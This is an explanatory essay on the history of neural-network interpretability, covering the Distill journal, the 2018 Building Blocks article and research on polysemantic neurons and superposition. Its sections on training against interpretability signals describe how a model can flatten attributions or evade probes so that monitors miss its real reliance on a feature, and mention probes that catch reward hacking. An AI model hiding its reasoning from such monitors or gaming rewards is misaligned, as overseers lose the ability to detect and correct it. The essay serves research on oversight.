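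Credit was again the obstacle, because universities hire and promote machine learning researchers largely for conference papers, which reviewers tend to judge by whether they beat the previous best result. Someone who spends a year finding out what an existing model has learned may get little credit for it. Hubinger presents Distill as an "adapter" between the two systems. It published visualizations and explanations, supported the interactive diagrams they often need, and looked enough like an ordinary journal for academics to cite it.

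Olah thought researchers might have other reasons to switch. Interpretability didn't require the enormous computers that only a few labs could afford, and there were still plenty of easy discoveries to make. He also wanted to bring in neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complex systems that nobody had designed.

Hubinger writes that Olah founded Distill to deal with the credit problem, as part of this plan. Complaints about credit appear throughout the documents from 2017, but the safety purpose doesn't. Olah may still have had it in mind, since he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nine months before the launch. But in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), a podcast interview by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he explained the founding without mentioning safety. He had been frustrated that people wrote excellent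 explanations as blog posts that didn't help their careers.

The journal's contents were mixed too. ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists eight papers. They include the activation atlas article and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, but also a visual introduction to Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool. The simplest reading is that Olah and Carter founded Distill to get explanation recognized as research, and Olah later saw, or at least described, how this could serve safety.

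Some people working on alignment did read the essay. Raemon's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, quotes the essay's description of research debt at length and lists related posts, including one called "Call For Distillers". Most of those posts explain alignment researchers' own ideas to newcomers, which is close to what the essay asked for.

### Editors as authors

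Some of the doubts came up within days. Mullenbach (2017), in *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, welcomed the journal but reported a worry that a good explainer could "steal" citations from the paper that made the discovery. Mullenbach also expected companies to find it easier than universities to pay people to explain and visualize research. Distill warns authors that an article often takes more than 100 hours, which makes this second concern look reasonable.

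The publishing executive Kent Anderson made a harsher criticism in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), published in The Scholarly Kitchen. He reported that 21 of Distill's 26 authors worked at Google and that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. He must have been counting bylines rather than people, because the 12 are six bylines for Olah, five for Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after his article came out. Google staff also have 9 of the other 14 bylines.

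Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization. Anderson doubted it, since Google owned the web domain and he could find no record of a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and got no answer. He was also unimpressed by the output. Three organizations had announced the journal on the same day, but it had published ten pieces, only one of them from 2018. He liked the open reviewing but was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal".

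Anderson had spent his career in traditional publishing, and his advice to Distill included adding a management layer. His numbers are harder to dismiss than this advice. A commenter objected that IBM and Bell Labs had run house journals for decades, and Anderson replied that those journals carried their companies' names.

The editors' Distill update came out two months later. The editors didn't name Anderson in it, but they did address conflicts of interest. Few people did this kind of work and most of them knew each other, which the editors considered normal for a young field. They had been getting independent editors through the steering committee and wanted a more regular procedure. Under the new rules, an outside "acting editor" at arm's length from the authors would handle any article by one of the journal's own editors, and Distill would publish the acting editor's name. The editors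 also reported that Distill had over a million readers and averaged 23 citations per paper.

By 2021 the editors were more openly defending their practice of publishing their own articles in Distill. They thought these articles were a good thing about the journal, and said that worry about how it would look had led them to hold back several that readers would have valued.

Having an acting editor changes who makes the decision, but the community is still small. This matters especially for interpretability because *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and the activation atlas article each had at least one founding editor as an author. Publication in Distill is therefore weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than the words "peer-reviewed journal" suggest. Distill made the reviews of its published articles public, so readers can check them. Tests by other groups, such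 as the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, provide stronger evidence.

### The hiatus and what came after

Distill's editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs. In 2018 they estimated that helping an author with an article could take them 20 to 80 hours, and they might still have to reject it. They dropped the official mentoring policy that year, but articles still took a lot of their time. In Distill (2021), published on 2 July, they announced a one-year hiatus and wrote about burnout. The hiatus is now indefinite, and the journal takes no submissions.

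The editors had also stopped believing the theory behind the journal, which was that a proper venue would bring academic credit and that credit would bring more of this work. They found that flexible institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, conservative ones weren't impressed even if it appeared in Distill, and very few were in between. They also decided that credit was a smaller bottleneck than the enormous amount of work these articles took and the shortage of people with both scientific and design skills. Olah told Wiblin in an interview that if a tutorial counts the same as a typical paper but takes, say, five times the effort, only people who badly want to write tutorials will do it, since the credit isn't worth the effort.

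Distill's own statistics fit the a + bN model very well. A million readers for the 12 papers it had published by August 2018 is at least 83,000 per paper on average. If the authors put in 100 hours and an editor 80, an article makes up for that time once it saves each reader about eight seconds. Many visitors probably glanced at a diagram and left, so the real break-even figure is higher, but it would have to be very much higher for the articles to take more of the field's time than they saved. However, a handful of people put in the 180 hours, and they mostly didn't get the credit that was supposed to reward them.

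This also undermines much of the 2019 plan for changing the field, at least the part that relied on an adapter. The editors instead attributed Distill's influence to mentoring, encouragement, a free template that many outsiders used, and the articles themselves. Olah valued the journal as a demonstration of what an interpretability article could be. He was also proud of experiments such as a published discussion of a controversial paper, for which researchers spent months writing responses. All of this may well have done more to attract people to interpretability than academic credit could, though it's hard to know.

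Distill's editors recommended that researchers self-publish future work on standalone websites or submit it to VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. They preferred standalone sites to an organization's blog because a blog article seems to belong to the organization, which can put off outside collaborators. Olah's team at Anthropic instead started the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, a company site that publishes its interpretability research as long, illustrated articles in the Distill style. The site is openly Anthropic's own publication, which removes the ambiguity that Anderson had complained about.

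In *Distilling Research at Scale*, written four years after the hiatus began, Oderinwale (2025) still saw no successor to Distill and thought that explanations were falling further behind the volume of new research. A typical Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer. Oderinwale mainly proposed building diagrams and interactive components that other authors can reuse, so that each new explanation takes less work to write.

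## The Building Blocks article of 2018, between user trust and oversight

By late 2017, Olah and his colleagues had a picture for every channel of InceptionV1, but they couldn't yet connect the pictures to what the network does in practice. Olah and Satyanarayan described this gap in the Google research blog post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article they wrote with five co-authors to try to close it. Distill published the article on 6 March 2018. It combines feature visualization with attribution in interactive diagrams, so a reader can point at part of a photograph and see what the network detected there and which labels that supported. Towards the end of the article, the team also proposed making AI safer by training models on feedback about how they reach their decisions.

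### Pictures in place of neuron numbers

The main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. At each of 196 positions in the photograph, the layer mixed4d produces an activation vector of 528 numbers. One of these vectors might show that neuron 97 fired strongly and neuron 412 hardly fired, which isn't much help even to an expert.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues replaced each neuron's number with its feature visualization image and sorted the images by activation. They called the result a semantic dictionary. For a position on the puppy's head, the strongest entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and some fur. They also drew whole layers at once, with one combined image for each position, and made each image larger where the activation vector was larger.

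"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses images rather than word labels, on the grounds that words would lose too much. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, for example, which seem to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings. Some patterns are familiar but have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The network may also have learned patterns that no human language has words for.

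Anthropic researchers returned to describing activations in words in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Both copies learn to make the rebuilt vector more accurate. Anthropic used the descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Words suit language models better than they suited InceptionV1, because a language model's activations can represent things like a user's occupation, which has no obvious picture. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

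A semantic dictionary of words or pictures is useful only if each entry means roughly the same thing every time. The 2018 team knew that some neurons don't meet this condition because they respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed.

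### What the floppy ear contributed

A detector can be very active and still have no influence on the label. To estimate its influence, the team multiplied the neuron's activation by a gradient:

attribution of neuron i = a_i · ∂y/∂a_i

where a_i is the activation and y is the logit of the class in question. The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed the same all the way down.

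Here is a small case with made-up numbers:

| Detector | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Attribution, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Snout | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Striped fur | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The floppy ear raises the Labrador logit by 2.4 and lowers the tiger cat logit by 1.5, so it favours Labrador by 3.9. The snout favours Labrador by only 0.6, even though it is more active than the striped fur, which favours tiger cat by 2.7. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" includes a diagram of this comparison for the real network, with a feature visualization image beside each score.

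A detector with an activation of zero always gets an attribution of zero, so if the network had rejected "tiger cat" partly because it found no whiskers, the table would not show this.

The same calculation works for all 103,488 neurons in mixed4d. The team summed the results at each position to get a heatmap of where the evidence was, and for each channel to get a list of which detectors mattered. Either total can hide effects that cancel out. For example, a detector that adds 2 to a logit at the puppy's head and subtracts 2 at the kitten's has a total of zero, so it drops out of the list.

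An ordinary saliency map traces the result back to the pixels and covers one class at a time. The team doubted both choices. A pixel's meaning depends heavily on the pixels around it, and a change in brightness alters every pixel without changing what the picture shows. They preferred to ask whether a feature the network had detected, such as a floppy ear, mattered to the result. They also calculated each position's attribution to all 1,000 classes before compressing the results into a single map.

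The Building Blocks article also smoothed the gradient for these maps, because max pooling leaves a heatmap speckled. The true gradient goes entirely to the largest activation, but the article divided it in proportion to activation, so neighbouring activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The resulting heatmap is easier to read but no longer shows exactly what the network computes.

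Attribution between hidden layers uses the same formula, with a later neuron's activation in place of the logit. A reader who clicks on the floppy-ear channel can see which channels in an earlier layer drove it and which later channels it supported. By following these links, the reader can build an account of the decision from textures to ears to "Labrador retriever". The team trusted attribution most between neighbouring layers, where the calculation is essentially linear. It is less reliable over longer distances, given the general doubts about attribution methods.

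### From 100,000 neurons to a few groups

Nobody can read 103,488 attributions, and even 528 channels are too many for one display. But many neurons are active together, so the team looked for groups that could stand in for them. They arranged the layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ W · H

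Each group has a column in W, which records where in the photograph the group is active, and a row in H, which records how much of each channel it contains. Non-negative matrix factorization chooses W and H, using no negative numbers, to make the squared differences between their product and A as small as possible. With six groups, W and H together hold 4,344 numbers for mixed4d, about 4 percent as many as A.

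Suppose a layer has only three positions and three channels:

| Position | Ear detector | Snout detector | Stripe detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Puppy's cheek | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitten's back | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. A "puppy" group combines the ear and snout detectors in the ratio 2 to 1, and is twice as strong at the ear as at the cheek. A "kitten" group contains only the stripe detector. Real activations never divide this neatly, so the approximation always loses some information.

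If the program could use negative numbers, it could fit the table more closely with the same number of groups. But one group might then add a snout that another subtracts, and neither group would mean much alone. The team found that groups without negative numbers seemed more independent and easier to interpret.

They could also choose what to factorize. Groups based on activations summarize what the network detected, while groups based on attributions summarize what caused its answer. With the husky classifier from the earlier example, a large patch of grass could take up a whole activation group without affecting the label, and a little snow in one corner could have a big effect but get no group. Someone auditing the classifier would be more likely to find the snow by factorizing the attributions.

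The groups have other limits as an auditing tool. The program calculates new groups for every photograph, so an auditor can't check a group once and then rely on it. The team also tried to make the groups in different layers fit together by splitting each activation according to the later groups it contributes to, but they expected someone to find a better method. They estimated that a person would need hours to go through the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly, and a display with six groups mostly leaves that tail out. This omission matters because the team was worried about biases that are faintly present throughout a model's behaviour, which could easily be spread across those channels.

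### The article's readers and its reasons

The article opens with three reasons people need to be able to explain networks' decisions: to build confidence in how the networks will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. Most of the rest is for researchers in machine learning and interface design. The team thought machine learning researchers had developed powerful techniques without making them usable, and interface researchers hadn't engaged deeply enough with those techniques.

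Google's publicity focused on understanding and curiosity. The research blog post compares the new diagrams to an MRI scan and makes no safety argument. Six days later, Olah (2018) told general readers in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* that nobody really knew how a network decides whether a dog is a retriever or a beagle, also without mentioning safety. He came a little closer to a safety argument in a New York Times report, *Google Researchers Are Learning How Machines Learn* (2018), saying that seeing even part of a decision gives "insight into the possible ways it can fail".

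In the article's conclusion, by contrast, the team wrote that interpretability could help with "meaningful human oversight" and with building "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Safety researchers would have recognized the word "aligned", though readers who came for the visualizations might not have noticed it.

In the acknowledgments, the team thanks Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano for conversations about "the relationship of interpretability to safety". Amodei and Christiano had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Olah two years earlier. They also co-wrote a 2017 paper with Brown on training models from human feedback, which the article cites in its safety proposal. The acknowledgments don't specify what each person contributed, but the proposal probably came at least partly out of these conversations.

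According to the article's note on contributions, the techniques began with demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015 by combining feature visualization, activations and dimensionality reduction. Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution. So safety probably influenced what the team thought the tools were for more than how they designed them.

The article's opening and conclusion are in some tension, because someone who wants confidence in a model hopes the diagram will show a good reason for its answer, while someone overseeing the model needs the diagram to expose a bad one. The team's standard for a trustworthy interface was that the information it displays shouldn't lead people to wrong conclusions about the model, which could serve both.

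A display can fail this standard even if everything it shows is accurate. If every group in a display of the husky photograph were accurate but the display left out the snow, a viewer could reasonably conclude that the background doesn't matter. The only way to find out whether a display meets the standard is to see what people conclude from it, and the team reported no tests with users. They described their interfaces as speculative and wrote that there was room for improvement on this point.

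### Feedback on how a model decides

The safety proposal starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues gave "creating interesting art" as an extreme example, but thought the problem arises more or less whenever humans are involved. The 2017 paper on human feedback addressed this problem by having people compare examples of a model's behaviour. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce behaviour that the second scores highly.

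But people can only correct problems they notice. A model might discriminate so subtly that a person judging its answers can't point to anything wrong. Or it might make decisions in a way that has bad consequences only in situations that never come up during training. The team's solution was to let people use interpretability interfaces to see the model's decision process and give feedback on that as well. This might train models to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

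Two networks might both give a photograph of a husky on snow a "husky" logit of 4, one relying on the dog and the other on the snow. Someone who sees only the labels will approve of both equally, but someone who also sees the attributions will object to the second.

The team described no experiment, but they did mention in a note that essentially all their techniques are differentiable. This means that a training program can calculate how each weight affects what the interface displays, and then change the weights until the display improves. For the husky classifier, the program could minimize

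L = L_task + λ · A_snow

where L_task is the usual measure of error, A_snow is the size of the attribution from the snow detector to the "husky" logit, and λ sets how much the attribution counts.

But the network can reduce A_snow while still relying on the snow. Suppose the snow detector has an activation s and contributes 4 · min(s, 1) to the logit. The contribution rises with s until s reaches 1, and then stays at 4. If s is 3 in this photograph, the contribution is flat, so the gradient is zero and the attribution is 3 × 0 = 0. The interface shows no sign that snow matters, but if someone removed the snow, s would fall to zero and the logit would fall by 4.

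The team warned of this danger immediately after the proposal: "if we aren't careful, this may lead to the model fooling us". They noted that others had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. In the husky example, flattening the contribution may take a smaller change to the weights than learning to recognize huskies properly.

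Editing the snow out of the photograph would expose this trick. But if the developers add that check to the loss as well, training will favour any use of the snow that the check misses. The team recognized that this kind of feedback puts interpretability techniques in an adversarial setting, and gave this as one reason people need to be able to trust the interfaces.

### Training on internal signals in 2025 and 2026

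Most work on this idea now concerns language models and usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one thing from a model's activations. Guillaume Alain, who reviewed the 2018 article for Distill, had co-written an early paper on probes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, proposed two ways of training a model against a probe. Their reason, close to the one given in 2018, is that a probe can reward a good internal process as well as a good output. They also raised the same concern, in the form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure may stop being reliable once it becomes a target. Simple versions of this training can indeed teach a model to evade detection by the probe instead of changing its behaviour.

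Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoided the problem in one case. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and wanted to stop a language model with 12 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3, from hallucinating, which means stating falsehoods as fact. Their system works like this:

1. Gemma writes a long factual answer. One probe picks out the individual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
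2. When a claim looks false, the system asks Gemma whether to keep, retract or correct it, and Gemma writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response, and further probes on the copy's activations estimate whether the response has fixed the problem.
4. The training program uses this estimate as the main part of the reward.

Because the reward probes read only the frozen copy, the model in training can raise its score only by writing something that scores better, not by changing its own activations. The 2018 idea was instead to calculate gradients through the interface, which would specify exactly how to change the activations.

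The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model without the probes' help, while 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Even the untrained model gained about 25 points from having corrections inserted in its text, according to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimated that using a larger model with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

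After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the original's, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that this could change with more training. They used the same AI judge, with the same prompts and tools, to label the probes' training data and to evaluate the results. Errors in the judge's standards could affect both, so they checked many of its labels by hand.

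This is good evidence that developers can train on a probe's signal and keep the probe usable, at least for one behaviour in a fairly small model. It is much weaker evidence for the 2018 proposal, because the reward during training depends on what the model wrote. Scoring outputs with the probes takes little compute, but the frozen copy would give a correction the same score whether the model reached it through good or bad reasoning.

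Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its co-founder Thomas McGrath, describes a more ambitious plan that is closer to the original idea. A model trained on maths written in a pirate's voice, for example, learns both the maths and the voice, and McGrath wants developers to be able to keep the maths and discard the voice. He estimates how strongly the text affects each internal feature by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient along that feature, much as the 2018 team did for a logit. Deleting the part of the gradient that corresponds to the voice fails, because the model finds another way to learn it, but he writes that other algorithms work.

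The Building Blocks article described a possible display of the training photographs that most caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, reported related work in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, making interpretability part of training from the beginning. It adds labels for human concepts to the training data and extra terms to the loss, in the same general form as the husky formula above. The paper predicts that this will be most effective while the model is still forming its representations. It also trains the model on inputs with parts replaced by a stand-in for "absent", because attribution depends on how the model responds to such inputs. The aim is a model that people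 can read more easily, which could help them give feedback on its reasons but doesn't in itself make those reasons good.

The strongest objection from safety researchers to using model internals in training is that developers should keep interpretability as a test set, separate from training, so that it can still reveal problems afterwards. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, took this seriously but wanted more research anyway. He argued that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that a model's internals may be the easiest place to specify some things, including whether it acted "for the right reasons". He also wasn't convinced that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a test set. He worried more about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so than about those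 that keep it fixed, because retraining could produce a model that no probe can read, while after training with a fixed probe, researchers could probably train a new one.

McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools must take little compute, whereas a final test can be slow and thorough. In the husky example, developers could penalize the gradient-based attribution during training and save the edited photographs for the test, which would catch the flattened contribution. But many tools may share a blind spot, and McGrath concedes that the most successful ones rely on a common assumption about how models represent things.

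Nanda said he would be very surprised if developers of the most advanced models started training on internals soon, because changing their training systems would be such a pain. Commenters on his post disagreed. One thought the changes would take a few days, and another pointed out that the reward models in ordinary human-feedback training are already much like probes, since they read a score from a language model's final layer. Goodfire has since reproduced its hallucination method on Silico, its platform for training language models, which is in private beta.

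Much of the current work uses internal signals to monitor models rather than to train them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is earning reward by cheating at its task. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring models' activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour among the team's main priorities. For years before that, the team had focused primarily on a long-term effort to understand networks fully.

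## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, from 2017

Semantic dictionaries and neuron-by-neuron audits work only if each neuron has a fairly consistent meaning. In November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published a counterexample in *Feature Visualization*. They used their diversity term to generate several images for unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer, and got cats and foxes but also car bodies. They wrote that such examples suggest neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding neural networks.

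*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described such a mixture, an image for a hidden neuron that is part yellow dog and part bathtub. Optimization often produced the same hybrid from different starting images, so the mixture probably wasn't caused by one particular starting image.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and his co-authors called these neurons "poly-semantic". They used the word while discussing whether people can trust interpretability displays, and mentioned safety and fairness as high-stakes cases. They suggested showing several diverse images for each mixed neuron, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons with clearer meanings. They also thought an imperfect detector could still be useful to think about, which seems right for someone exploring a network, but an auditor can't accept flaws as readily.

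### What a mixed neuron does to an audit

Suppose a semantic dictionary shows unit 55 as a cat's face, and the network labels a photograph of a dog beside a parked car "tiger cat". The attribution list shows unit 55 adding 2 to the tiger cat logit. The auditor would naturally look for something cat-like about the dog, although the car excited the neuron. Editing out the car would show this, but an auditor relying on the dictionary would have no reason to try it. Carter and colleagues later used reused detectors to get a photograph misclassified.

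An auditor can also miss a concept that the network spreads over many neurons. Suppose snow adds 3 to the "husky" logit through twelve channels that contribute 0.25 each, while two dog detectors contribute 1.5 and 1. The dog detectors come first in a list of channels sorted by contribution, and switching off any one snow channel lowers the logit by only 0.25. If each of the twelve channels responds mainly to something else, there may be no snow in any of their feature visualizations.

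This kind of attribution also works for combinations of channels, so someone who knew which combination represents snow could add up the twelve contributions and get 3. But in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and weren't sure that especially meaningful ones existed.

### Neurons against random directions

A direction here is a fixed mixture of neurons. If a layer has two neurons, their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each neuron is one of the axes. An arrow halfway between the axes is a direction that mixes the two neurons equally. Researchers had already disagreed about whether the axes are any more meaningful than other directions.

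In the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues compared the held-out images that most activated a single unit with those that scored highest along a random direction, and reported no difference in how interpretable the two sets were. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit seemed to pick out a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction a loop at the lower left. They reported the same result for AlexNet. However, they judged the images by eye and didn't count how often each kind of direction was interpretable.

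In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgment with a score. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. The unit's score for a concept was the area where those regions overlapped the concept, divided by the total area that either covered. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

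They then rotated the 256 axes of one AlexNet layer at random, so that every new unit was a mixture of the old ones. For example, rotating a cat neuron and a car neuron by 45 degrees gives two units that each respond to both cats and cars. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network's output needn't change. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original.

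The two results conflict less than they seem to, because people are good at finding something in common among a row of images, while Bau and colleagues required a match with a fixed list of concepts. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors reported that random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did.

The rotation experiment doesn't rule out mixed neurons either. A unit needed a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector, which is an overlap of about 8 percent if the unit's regions and the concept's are equally large. Bau and colleagues also kept only the best label for each unit, although they knew that a unit could detect several concepts. A neuron like unit 55 could therefore be labeled a cat detector, with no mention of its response to cars. The experiment is good evidence that individual neurons are better places to look for concepts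 than random mixtures of neurons, but it doesn't show that one label describes everything a neuron does.

### Three features in two neurons

*Zoom In*, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in Distill in 2020, introduced a possible explanation for these neurons. Olah and Cammarata had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. The team called this superposition.

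In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the features then can't all have a neuron to themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues gave examples of toy networks that clearly used superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes features extracted from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, treats these examples as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations.

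The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When feature 1 is active with strength 1, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). A later layer can estimate each feature by multiplying the activations by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. If the later layer sets negative values to zero, it gets the correct values of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

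| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Estimates of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Each of the two neurons changes its activation for at least two of the three features, so neither neuron has a single meaning. Unlike neurons in InceptionV1, these can have negative activations. The scheme recovers a feature exactly when it occurs alone, recovers each feature at half its correct strength when two occur together, and recovers none when all three do.

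This matters more when features are often active together. If three features are each independently active in 1 percent of inputs, only about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57 percent. Superposition therefore works best for rare features, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and it also requires a task that tolerates small errors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same pattern in toy models, where the most common and important features get their own neurons and the rarer ones share. This makes auditing harder, because auditors are often looking for something that a model rarely does.

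Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. The rotated cat and car neurons are an example, since two neurons hold only two features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that training can produce mixed neurons by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

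Whether a neuron responds to several unrelated things also depends partly on how categories are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the categories are as broad as "mammal" and two if they are species. The cats and foxes that unit 55 responds to could therefore count as one thing, but the cars are harder to fit into the same category. They may still share something with the animals that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, allows that some concepts may have no natural human description and says researchers have paid them little attention.

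### Sparse dictionaries

If superposition is the problem, a researcher can try to recover the original directions. Anthropic (2023) did this for a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, citing the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 as an example of why neurons weren't natural units for people to understand. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. In its simplest form, training minimizes

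‖a − Σ_j f_j d_j‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

where a is the activation vector, d_j is a direction of length one in the dictionary, f_j is how much of it to use (never less than zero), and λ sets the price of using more.

In the three-feature example, a dictionary based on the neurons would need four entries, one for the positive side and one for the negative side of each neuron. It could rebuild feature 2 from 0.5 of one entry and 0.87 of another, with a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary with the three true directions needs only one entry to rebuild feature 2, with a penalty of λ. The true directions therefore have a lower penalty, provided that features usually occur alone. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, adding an entry for the pair gives a lower penalty than using their separate entries, so the dictionary reflects the training data as well as the network.

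Sparse autoencoders have also worked on InceptionV1, the network where the problem first came up. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), mixed neurons had been an obstacle to the Clarity team's research on circuits. The paper used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in the network's early layers that the neuron-by-neuron account had missed.

But the rebuilt activations leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means inserting several, which could lower performance further. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that the tools could be useful anyway. An auditor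 needs to know whether the missing part includes the behaviour they're looking for, which a single figure for lost performance can't show.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also raises some doubt about directions themselves, because increasing a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. For instance, if a is a feature's strength, a later neuron that computes max(0, a − 1) outputs 0 when the strength is 0.5 and 1 when it is 2. A dictionary entry with one label for the feature would hide this difference.

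### The return to neurons in 2026

Cammarata, one of the two people who found the car circuit, no longer thinks it shows superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published in October 2026 after moving to Goodfire, he writes that nothing later in the network reads the car back out of the dog neurons. He says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

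Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. In the original's last layer, he and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons. (Activation atlases may have looked more orderly at that depth because they show combinations of neurons.) After he added newer architectural improvements, without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated categories.

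This seriously challenges the idea that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated things into the same ones. The 2017 observation still holds, because unit 55 in the original InceptionV1 responds to cats, foxes and cars. Cammarata himself found that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He disputes the explanation for why neurons look mixed, and questions whether researchers should have given up on them as the basic units. A cleaner InceptionV1, like the adversarially trained networks described earlier, is of limited help to someone who has to inspect the old one.

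Cammarata's best-known estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent aren't yet understood. A neuron that responded to cats with positive activations and cars with negative ones would count as two poles with one main job each. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

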